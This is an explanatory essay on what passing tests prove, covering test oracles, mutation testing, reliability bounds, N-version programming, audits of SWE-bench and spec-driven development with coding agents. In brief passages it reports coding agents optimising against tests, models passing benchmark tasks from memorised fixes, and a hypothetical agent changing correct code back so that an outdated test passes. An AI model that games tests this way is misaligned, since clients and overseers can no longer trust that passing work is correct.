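Rejecting the Virtual Case File still hurt FBI agents. The bureau announced a replacement, Sentinel, in the same month that it gave up on the project, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006). But the Niskanen Center's *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* describes a decade of failure before the bureau succeeded, partly by letting its own staff attempt the job.

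## What a passed test suite shows

Queensland's testers found hundreds of defects, and its managers had to decide what to do about them. A pass would have been harder to interpret. If an invoice module returns one wrong total, the client knows the module has a fault, provided the expected total was right, whereas a correct total shows only that the module handled that invoice correctly.

A passed test suite shows that one version of the program, on one system, gave acceptable results for a finite list of inputs. The client also has to know how those inputs were chosen before concluding anything about other inputs, and has to trust the oracle used to judge the results before concluding that the program does what the client wants.

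### Where the expected results come from

A short script can generate a million test invoices overnight, but somebody still has to work out the correct total for each one. Barr and colleagues call this the oracle problem. When they surveyed the field, they found that researchers had spent nearly forty years on generating test inputs automatically and had paid much less attention to automating the judgment of outputs.

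The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that some programs are untestable in practice, because no oracle exists or because working out the right answer takes too much effort. Engineers may be unable to test a program that calculates the stresses in a new kind of bridge, because they wrote it to find answers they didn't have. The invoice module is easier to test, because a clerk can check a total in a minute.

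A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. If the client's accounts round tax once per invoice, one line of £3.33 and three lines of £1.11 should give the same total. The module that rounds each line gives two different totals, so the tester can tell it is wrong without working out the correct total. But the tester has to think of the relation first, and a module that returned £4.00 for every invoice would pass this test.

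### Coverage and mutation testing

Programmers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Here is the core of the per-line invoice module, with amounts in pence:

```
tax = 0
for amount in lines:
    tax = tax + round(amount / 5)
total = sum(lines) + tax
```

A test using an invoice with a single line of £1.11 runs all four lines of code, so its line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage, a stricter measure, shows whether the tests took every decision in the program both ways. The only decision here is whether to repeat the loop or stop, and the test does both. It therefore has 100% branch coverage too, but it doesn't reveal that the module rounds in the wrong place.

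Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the module contains code for rejecting invalid amounts and no test submits an invalid amount, a coverage report will show that the code never ran. But if the supplier forgot to write that code, the report won't show that it is missing.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. A good suite should fail on most of the mutants. The table lists six changes to the module the client wants, which rounds once per invoice, and shows which changes each of two tests would detect.

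| Change to the module | One line of £1.11 | Three lines of £1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 25% tax | Caught | Caught |
| Round the tax on each line | Missed | Caught |
| Round the tax down | Missed | Caught |
| Ignore every line after the first | Missed | Caught |
| Accept up to 10,000 lines instead of 1,000 | Missed | Missed |
| Add up the lines in reverse order | Missed | Missed |

The single-line test catches only one of the six mutants, although its coverage is complete. Catching the fifth requires an invoice with more than 1,000 lines. No test can catch the sixth, because adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same sum. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, but no tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody may have to check the surviving mutants by hand.

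Most mutation tools make simple changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, so they might never produce the per-line version, which moves the rounding into the loop. The method relies on the idea that tests which catch small slips will also catch most real mistakes, and that may not hold for a misread requirement.

A high mutation score also doesn't show that the tests' expected results are right. Suppose the supplier delivers the per-line module and writes its tests by recording what that module returns. The version the client wants would then count as a mutant, and more thorough tests would be more likely to reject it.

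### How many passes exclude a given failure rate

Testing the software on a random sample of real use can give the client an upper limit on how often it will fail in practice, much as a pollster estimates a vote. Neither coverage nor a mutation score measures this rate.

Suppose the module fails on a fraction *p* of the invoices the client will really send. The client tests *n* invoices that it picks at random and independently from that population. Each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that they all pass is

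(1 − p)ⁿ.

The client wants a module this bad to have only a small chance of passing, at most *a*. It therefore needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(a). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the client sets *p* to 0.001 and *a* to 0.01. The formula gives −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or about 4,602.9, so the client needs 4,603 tests without a failure. A module with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all, so the result also excludes every higher rate.

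| Failure rate to exclude | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which the figure of 4,603 comes up. A utility company offered to show its regulator that its software system for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it was needed. The company planned to run 5,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software.

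The contract for the invoice module used 200 past invoices as acceptance tests. If these were a random sample and all passed, the client could be 99% confident only that the failure rate was below about 2.3%. A client that sends 10,000 invoices a day could still be sending more than 200 wrong ones daily.

If one test fails, the total number of tests the client needs to reach the same conclusion about the 1 in 1,000 rate rises to 6,636. For a reactor, somebody would also have to fix the fault, and the obvious next step would be to repeat the original test on the repaired system. Littlewood and Wright argue that this can be too lenient because it ignores the earlier failure. Their alternative starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on all the results so far. If the system fails on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version has to handle another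 5,635 in a row. If the failure comes on the 4,602nd, the repaired version has to handle only 2,033 more.

They also point out that a system with an unfixed fault will eventually pass if the client keeps repeating the test. Similarly, a client who commissions many modules and keeps the first one that passes may end up with a faulty one. Suppose a hundred modules each fail on 1 invoice in 1,000, and each is tested on its own random sample of 4,603 invoices. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

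Even an honest pass at 99% confidence doesn't mean that trouble is unlikely over a long period. On Littlewood and Wright's starting assumption, the probability of *m* further successes in a row after *n* successes is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 4,602 successes, the chance of getting through another 4,603 emergencies without a failure is exactly one half. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most software, because the calculation starts by assuming an even chance that the system fails more than half the time. But it shows why a client should ask how often the software will be used, as well as what failure rate the tests rule out.

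Sampling is impractical for showing that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. To exclude a failure rate of one per billion hours at 99% confidence, a tester would have to run the software for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is over 500,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend.

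### When the bound does not apply

If all 4,603 of the client's tests used single-line invoices, the per-line module would pass every one, because the two ways of rounding give the same result on a single line. The bound would then apply only to single-line invoices.

A random sample of last year's invoices is much better, but it can't include products that the client hasn't started selling. Hamlet (1985) was wary of the "supposed" distribution of real use, so *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* proposed a theory of release testing that didn't sample from it. This worry seems manageable for an established business with stable customers, but a new product has no real use to sample.

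Tests that a skilled tester chose in order to expose faults don't count towards *n* either. The invoice contract included 20 invented invoices, such as the one with three lines of £1.11, and they could easily expose more faults than the 200 real ones. But they don't show how often those faults would occur in practice, so a client has reason to use both kinds.

The formula also assumes that the supplier finished the program before anyone drew the sample. A supplier who has the tests can store the 4,603 expected totals in a table and look them up. The program would then pass even if it got every other invoice wrong, so passing would not rule out any failure rate. An honest supplier also weakens the evidence by fixing whatever fails and rerunning the tests, and coding agents can optimise against tests this way very quickly. To restore the bound, the client has to draw a new sample after the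 supplier has stopped changing the code.

Finally, *p* is the rate of failures that the oracle can detect. If the person who calculated the expected totals also misread the rounding rule, a larger sample won't reveal the mistake.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A client who can't check thousands of totals by hand could commission a second module from another supplier and compare the two modules' totals. Testers call the second program a pseudo-oracle. Engineers have also run several versions of critical software side by side and used the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Both methods work best if the versions make different mistakes. If two modules each fail on 1 invoice in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same invoice about once in a million invoices.

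In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently from the same specification also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They all worked from the same specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment that allowed the researchers to remove ambiguities. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each of them 15 sample inputs with the answers.

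Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each student. The researchers ran all the accepted programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, almost 1% of the total. A program with that failure rate has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests at the first attempt, so it isn't surprising that one passed.

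However, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and three or more failed on 704. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, the expected numbers would have been about 126 and fewer than one.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer checked for only one of these. Coverage also can't reveal this mistake, because the code for the other angle doesn't exist. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but sometimes gave the wrong answer because of the computer's limited precision.

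The programmers' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap in their faults. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Testing may also remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

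A second version can still be a useful oracle. Versions 3 and 20, from different universities, failed on 2,297 and 936 inputs respectively. Both failed on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. But version 3 was right on the other 611 inputs where version 20 failed, so comparing the two would have caught at least 65% of version 20's failures. It would have caught nearly all of them if the failures had been independent.

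Knight and Leveson studied only one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method later argued that a better development process would make the errors independent. However, Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from their specification. Most clients' specifications have not been checked as thoroughly as theirs, and two suppliers who read "add 20% tax, rounded to the penny" could easily both choose to round each line.

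Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with creating many versions of a program from one specification. Previously, N versions cost about N times as much as one. Programs from the same model seem at least as likely to share mistakes as programs by students at two universities, because they all come from the same training. Knight and Leveson's data can't show how many mistakes they would share.

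### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

Tests can also reject software that the client would be happy with, if they demand something the client never needed.

The chance that a passing module is good depends on both of the test suite's error rates and on the supplier. Suppose a suite wrongly rejects 5% of good modules and wrongly accepts 25% of bad ones. If a strong supplier submits 100 modules, of which 60 are good, the tests pass 57 good modules and 10 bad ones, so a passing module has an 85% chance of being good. If a weaker supplier submits 100 modules, of which only 20 are good, the same tests pass 19 good modules and 20 bad ones, and the chance falls to 49%.

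Few clients can measure these error rates, because they seldom apply the same kind of test to hundreds of pieces of work. Benchmarks for coding agents do this routinely. One of the best known, SWE-bench, uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the user's description and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). SWE-bench then runs tests that the agent can't see on the patched code. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The user's description serves as the specification, and the hidden tests serve as the acceptance tests.

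In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three experts checking each one independently. It kept 500 that seemed fair and named the set SWE-bench Verified. Two years later OpenAI found that many of the 500 were still unfair.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the first audit, from February. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results of the second, from July, which covered SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

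| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher making the final judgment; separately, five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 by the agent review, 249 by the engineers |
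| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

In the first audit, OpenAI judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed. It examined only tasks that gave its model trouble, so this percentage is not an estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If OpenAI's judgments are right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python type hints, which note what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. An agent could solve the problem perfectly and still fail because it had called its function something else. This is a fault in the interface specification, which omitted a name the supplier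 needed to pass the tests.

In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics package, had fixed three problems in one change, but the task described only one while the tests covered all three. Agents often made the described fix correctly and then failed on the other two. An outsourcing supplier would call the two undescribed fixes new requirements, as SAIC did with some of the FBI's complaints.

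For the first audit, OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail. This helped it find tests that reject correct work, but the sample was likely to leave out tasks whose tests accept wrong work, because a model would usually pass them.

The July audit found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the agent review. The difference suggests that experts don't easily agree on when a test checks enough. The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases.

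OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its February recommendation that other developers use SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass with correct work, no honest agent could score above 70%. Some of the broken tasks must therefore have been passable, for instance because the tests were too weak or because the agent guessed what the tests required.

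The first audit also found that a model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. The projects are public, so their code and release notes end up in the text that companies use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some original fixes. A supplier who had seen the tests would have a similar advantage, though the models' exposure may have been unintentional.

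OpenAI reported no outside check of either audit. It develops coding models, so it has an interest in finding that the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. But the audits also discredited one benchmark that OpenAI had curated and another that it had recommended, and anyone can look up the public tasks it gives as examples. The finding that many tasks are unfair seems solid, though the exact percentages depend on judgments that other engineers might make differently.

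### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It asked whether maintainers, the people who look after a software project and decide which changes it accepts, would add these patches to the software.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly.

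The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had already been merged into the project. That could reflect changing standards or disagreement between reviewers. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests after the adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment is rough, but a somewhat different one would probably not eliminate such a large gap.

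Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that did not match the rest of the project. These patches might satisfy a client who wants a working program and will never change it. Other rejected patches broke something elsewhere in the software or did not solve the reported problem, and the tests had missed this. METR found that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

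To see whether minor details explained the rejections, METR also counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. There was weaker evidence that the gap was growing over time, but that evidence disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The study does not show that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later ones may do better. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. It favoured the agents in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers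 not to penalise patches that came without tests.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected an acceptable patch in only one of these tasks. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it examined were flawed, but it measured something different. It asked whether a correct patch could fail, and it looked only at tasks on which a strong model had often failed. METR asked whether particular failed patches were good, and a patch can be wrong even if the test that rejected it was unfair.

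## Written specifications for coding agents

Many of the unfair tasks in OpenAI's audits had descriptions that left out something the tests required. A client can make the same omission in a request, or prompt, to a coding agent, and the agent will often guess what is missing. In spec-driven development, the client and the agent first agree on a written specification, or spec, and the agent then writes the code from it. The spec is usually a text file in ordinary English. It is stored with the code, so colleagues and other agents can read it after the conversation is gone.

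The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specs in 73,030 public repositories (collections of a project's files and their change history) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these specs, 99.7% appeared in 2025 or later, though almost a fifth of the repositories came from a single service that generates apps automatically.

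### One feature in three tools

Three of the best-known tools, GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec, divide the work into similar steps. Suppose the client with the invoice module starts selling children's clothes, which are free of VAT. An invoice with three ordinary items at £1.11 and a child's coat at £5.00 should have 67p of tax and a total of £9.00.

A developer types a sentence or two about children's clothes, and the agent turns this into requirements with acceptance criteria. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes the form Kiro's criteria took when she tried it. One such criterion might be "Given three standard-rated lines of £1.11 and a zero-rated line of £5.00, when the module prices the invoice, then the tax is 67p and the total is £9.00." Someone who knows the accounts should check these figures.

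Next, the agent writes a design, which has to add a tax rate to each invoice line and identify every other module that sends invoices. A reviewer would want to know whether the agent missed one, such as the web shop. The agent then writes a task list: add the rate, change the web shop, write the tests. Once it has worked through the list, the result can be checked against the requirements.

The tools differ mainly in what they require of a person and in what happens to the spec afterwards.

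| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A spec for this change | A requirements document for the feature | A spec of what the change adds or alters |
| Design | Separate plan file | Separate design file | Separate design file |
| Tasks | Task list | Task list that cites requirement numbers | Task list |
| Approval | The user starts each step | The user approves each phase before the next | None required |
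| Check | On request | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request |
| Afterwards | The team decides whether to update the spec | The team keeps one current spec per feature | The tool merges the change into a current spec and archives the change |

In Kiro, a person approves the requirements before the agent writes the design, and the design before it writes the tasks. In Spec Kit, the developer types a command to start each step, which in effect approves the previous document. OpenSpec leaves any review to the team. Spec Kit users also write a "constitution", a list of principles that apply to every change, such as storing money in whole pence.

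As with the UK government's test plans, these approvals are worth little if nobody reads the documents closely.

### How long a spec lasts

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three ways of using a spec. In spec-first development, a developer writes a spec for one task and may then discard it. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the spec and updates it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the spec, and an agent regenerates the code from it.

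Suppose the client starts selling books, which also carry no VAT. A spec-first team would write a new spec about books and might no longer have the one about clothes. A spec-anchored team would add books to the existing spec and ask the agent to change the code to match. A spec-as-source team would make the same edit and have the agent write the module again.

Böckeler tried an early version of Tessl, a spec-as-source tool, which put a comment in each generated file telling people not to edit it. Piskala (2026) points out in *Spec-Driven Development* that carmakers already work in a similar way. Their engineers model a control algorithm in Simulink, test the model by simulation and generate code from it that nobody edits by hand. Simulink's code generator follows fixed rules, but a language model can write different code each time.

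Some teams keep the spec for every change but never combine them into one. To find out how the invoice module should treat books today, someone would have to read the old specs in order. Of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, ten kept a current spec, six kept a growing record of changes, and three discarded their specs after use.

### The case for writing it down first

Piskala mainly argues that AI models are good at completing patterns but cannot read minds. If a developer types "Add photo sharing to my app", the agent has to guess the file formats, the size limit and who can delete a photo. A spec can settle these questions in a few sentences by stating that users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, and that only the person who uploaded a photo can delete it.

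According to an O'Reilly article on how much to specify, a short prompt takes little effort to write, but the developer then has to review the output, explain what was missing, rerun the tests and look for the next gap. Throughout, the developer is acting as the oracle without having written down what the right answer is.

The numbers in favour of specs are less convincing than the reasoning. Piskala writes that controlled studies found error reductions of "up to 50%" when people refined the specs, but also calls the evidence nascent. "Up to" also gives the best result rather than a typical one. He also describes a financial services company whose teams wrote interface specifications and let the teams that would depend on them comment before anyone started coding. Integration then took 75% less time. That supports using interface specifications between teams, but doesn't show how much they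 help a coding agent.

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the specification is the program. He had a language model write a 926-word spec for a simple coding agent. Claude Code then followed a one-line instruction to implement the spec in a single Python file. Monperrus gave the resulting agent the same spec and instruction, and it wrote another agent. He checked both programs by hand and found they satisfied the spec.

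If s is the spec and F is the process of having an agent implement it, the experiment was

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀).

Compiler writers have long used a similar milestone, when a compiler can compile its own source code. Monperrus concludes that engineers should preserve and improve the spec rather than the code, because an agent can regenerate the code at any time. Engineers should therefore review the spec instead of every line of code. An error in the spec would reappear in each new version of the code, and an engineer can read the spec's 926 words in under five minutes.

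The experiment shows that a short spec can be enough for this kind of program. But coding agents are a familiar type of software, so the language model could probably fill many gaps in the spec from its training data, which would not include how a particular client rounds tax. The generated agent also sends its work to a language model, so its success in rewriting itself depended heavily on that model.

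Monperrus acknowledges that he tested a simple spec, that older models failed, and that longer specs are harder to check and may contradict themselves. He cites a 34,900-word spec from the company StrongDM as evidence that longer ones are workable. He suggests finding ambiguities by giving a spec to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. Even if the programs agree, they could share a mistake, as with Knight and Leveson's programs.

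### Too much to read

Böckeler tested Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and found they produced more text than the work justified. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit created many files that repeated each other and the existing code, and she wrote that she would rather review code than all those files. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output.

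She also found that the documents gave a false sense of control. In one case, the agent wrote notes describing some of the existing classes (units of program code), then later treated those notes as a new specification and wrote the classes again. In another, it went too far in applying one of the constitution's principles.

These were one engineer's trials of early versions, and models and tools have improved since. A better model would be less likely to duplicate the classes, but its documents might be just as long and take people as much time to read as they did in 2025.

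Specs also need maintenance. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes repositories where, after six months, the requirements, designs, plans and reports have become a second system beside the code. If nobody has time to update them, a new developer or agent may follow instructions that no longer apply.

### Is a complete spec just code?

Some programmers object that a spec detailed enough to settle every case is itself code. A computer needs exact instructions, so if the spec leaves a case open, the agent has to choose, and it may choose differently each time. To prevent this, someone has to write down every choice, which takes as much care as programming, in a language less suited to the job.

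Böckeler used Tessl to generate code several times from the same spec and got different results, so she made the spec more and more specific to make the results repeatable. The exercise reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification.

The objection is correct about clients who want to specify every detail, but few do. The invoice client cares about the tax and the total, not the order in which the module adds the lines. The postcondition specifies the rounding but not the steps of the calculation, much as Parnas recommended.

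However, the choices a spec leaves open become riskier when a team regenerates its code, because other modules may depend on behaviour that the old version happened to have, as Hyrum's law predicts. If an agent rewrites the invoice module, the module's response time and the wording of its error messages can both change, even though the old and new versions satisfy the spec. Regenerating code may take little effort, but each rewrite requires retesting the rest of the system.

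### How developers use specs

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google compared what tool makers recommend with what developers do. They interviewed 21 people, eight who had built spec tools and 13 who used them. They also analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which were relevant. The 266 active and fairly popular repositories they selected from their GitHub collection contained 36,890 specs. OpenSpec accounted for 78% of those specs, so the results describe its users better than Kiro's.

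Most tool makers said a spec should explain what to build and leave how to build it to the design. Most users put both in the spec. The researchers had an AI model judge a sample of 1,000 specs and estimated that 77.6% contained implementation detail, which took up a section or more in 58.2%. Users added detail for complex tasks and for things the agent couldn't know, such as a company's internal interfaces. One user said his team specified the method where they thought AI was weak.

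Including implementation detail seems sensible for a single task, but it makes a spec harder to keep current. Of the specs with such detail, 75% named things such as functions, files or library versions. If a programmer renames the function that rounds the tax, a spec that mentions it becomes wrong even though the invoices stay the same.

Most practitioners used specs selectively, mainly for large new features. They usually skipped them for small bugs and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for a spec during an urgent repair. An estimated 82% of the specs in the sample described new features. A team that works this way will have no written record of some later changes to those features.

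Three of the 13 users read their specs in full. Six read them partly or skimmed them, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Half of the tool makers read theirs in full. The people who read everything tended to work in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specs, so the difference may come from the workplace as much as from the role.

The repositories also contained few signs of review. In 98.3% of the files, all the recorded changes came from a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever changed a spec. Bots had written 68.5% of the comments on specs. People may have read or discussed the specs without leaving a record on GitHub.

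GitHub showed only one commit, or saved set of changes, for 81.5% of the study's spec files. This is weak evidence that people ignored specs after writing them, because over half of the files were OpenSpec's archived changes, which nobody is supposed to keep current. The researchers' count also missed a file's earlier commits if OpenSpec had moved it to the archive. Without the archived changes, about two-thirds of the files still had a single commit. Among the OpenSpec files meant to describe the current system, the share was 47.4%, and some of those may never have needed an update.

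Nearly all the interviewees checked their code mainly with tests that agents had written, and only some also read the code. An agent that writes the spec, the code and the tests can repeat one misunderstanding in all three. Eleven interviewees set acceptance criteria, defined tests or reviewed the agent's tests themselves. Two of those eleven described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The numbers are small, and people who find verification hard may be doing more difficult work, but the difference suggests that a client with little time should spend it on acceptance criteria.

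Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specs made agents more reliable. They couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same period, and one thought the better models accounted for most of the gain. A few also said that specs helped developers and other staff understand each other. A product owner had told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing".

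The interviewees had volunteered to talk about specs and were probably more enthusiastic about them than most developers, so the study is better evidence of how people use specs than of whether specs improve software.

### When students had to write specs first

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a university course in which eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with coding agents. The students had to write a dated spec for each part before its code, record their prompts, and state which agent, if any, had produced each commit.

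The assignment did not require students to write the specs themselves, and most didn't. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specs, and students declared only 1% handwritten. The other 30% had no declared origin, and agents wrote at least some of those too. One student's whole request was "you can write the spec". A pair of students asked for a spec for every part of the system in a 66-word prompt.

The specs that agents committed were more complete on paper, and 91% of them had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of specs with no declared origin. But only a third of the students who answered a survey agreed that the spec was truly theirs. A well-organised spec is therefore weak evidence that the client has thought about what it wants.

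Students revised only 12% of the specs after coding began, and the researchers could trace only 39% of the added lines of code to a spec. One pair had no specs until the day of the deadline, when a student asked an agent to write some with dates going back to the start of the project. The pair then replaced the project's history. Three of the backdated specs had dates from before the repository was created.

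The conditions encouraged this behaviour. Most of the students had little experience with autonomous agents, and they had only a week to meet the target. Only three pairs reached it, all partly with generated code that their applications never used. A professional team with more time would probably take its specs more seriously. But even when a client requires a spec before the code, an agent can produce a plausible one in minutes, before or after the code is finished.

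### When the spec and the code disagree

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had seen specs and code diverge. The researchers distinguish implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the spec while writing the code, from spec decay, in which later changes to the code leave the spec out of date.

Suppose the spec allows up to 1,000 lines per invoice, but the agent writes a module that accepts only 500. This is implementation drift, and the client should correct the code. If the agent instead builds the module correctly, but a year later a programmer raises the limit to 5,000 for a large customer without updating the spec, the problem is spec decay and the spec should be corrected by the client. Comparing the spec with the code would reveal the mismatch in both cases, but someone has to know the client's intent to tell which is wrong.

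Users reported implementation drift more often than tool makers did. Those who saw it tended to blame their instructions or the model, and responded by writing down conventions they had left unstated. People who saw spec decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specs. Some limited how many specs they kept, and others linked their specs together or built their own checks. One said a command for verifying the code against the spec worked about half the time.

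The tools in the study mainly checked the code when a change was complete. The researchers could not establish whether any tool later checked that the spec and the code still agreed. This later check is harder because a small change to one feature may contradict the specs of several others, and somebody has to find them all.

Updating the spec isn't enough either. *Spec-Driven Development* (Eisele, 2026) gives an example involving IBM's coding assistant, Bob, in which the design for a shopping-cart policy changed from 30 days to 90 but the code still used 30. The old tests passed because nobody had updated their expected results. Every requirement number was still linked to its code and tests, so a report on those links would have shown nothing wrong. This case fits neither of the two divergences that Agarwal and colleagues define, because the spec was current and the code was out of date.

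If an agent had correctly changed the limit to 90 days, one of the outdated tests would have failed, and the agent might have changed the limit back to 30. When a client changes a rule, it should update the expected result first and check that the old code fails the new test.

Eisele also tried more formal methods on a program that reserves stock. An automated check of a mathematical model found a sequence of events in which two customers could both reserve the last item, and a separate proof confirmed an arithmetic rule. Neither showed that the Java program matched the model, so he still needed tests and a review of the connection between the program and the model.

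### Specs compared with direct prompting

To find out whether specs improve the result, researchers would have to give comparable developers the same tasks and model, with and without a spec. The evidence Agarwal and colleagues review mostly does not meet this standard. One study they cite covered 88,052 proposed code changes, but it counted signs such as linked issues or references to design documents instead of examining the files these tools produce. Other studies covered four projects, a class of 14 students, or systems the researchers had built themselves.

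One team reported on Reddit that, in its own comparison, working with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of using specs, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's account, and the team may have lacked a good way to measure improvement, but it suggests that the extra tokens and time are easier to see than the benefit.

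*Taming vibe coding* (2026), from the software company commercetools, reports that three spec-driven frameworks produced comparable code. The frameworks differed in running costs, in how hard they were to learn, and in how reliably they gave the model the company's domain knowledge. A client may therefore have little reason to expect better code from one framework than from another, but this comparison doesn't show whether any of them is better than direct prompting.

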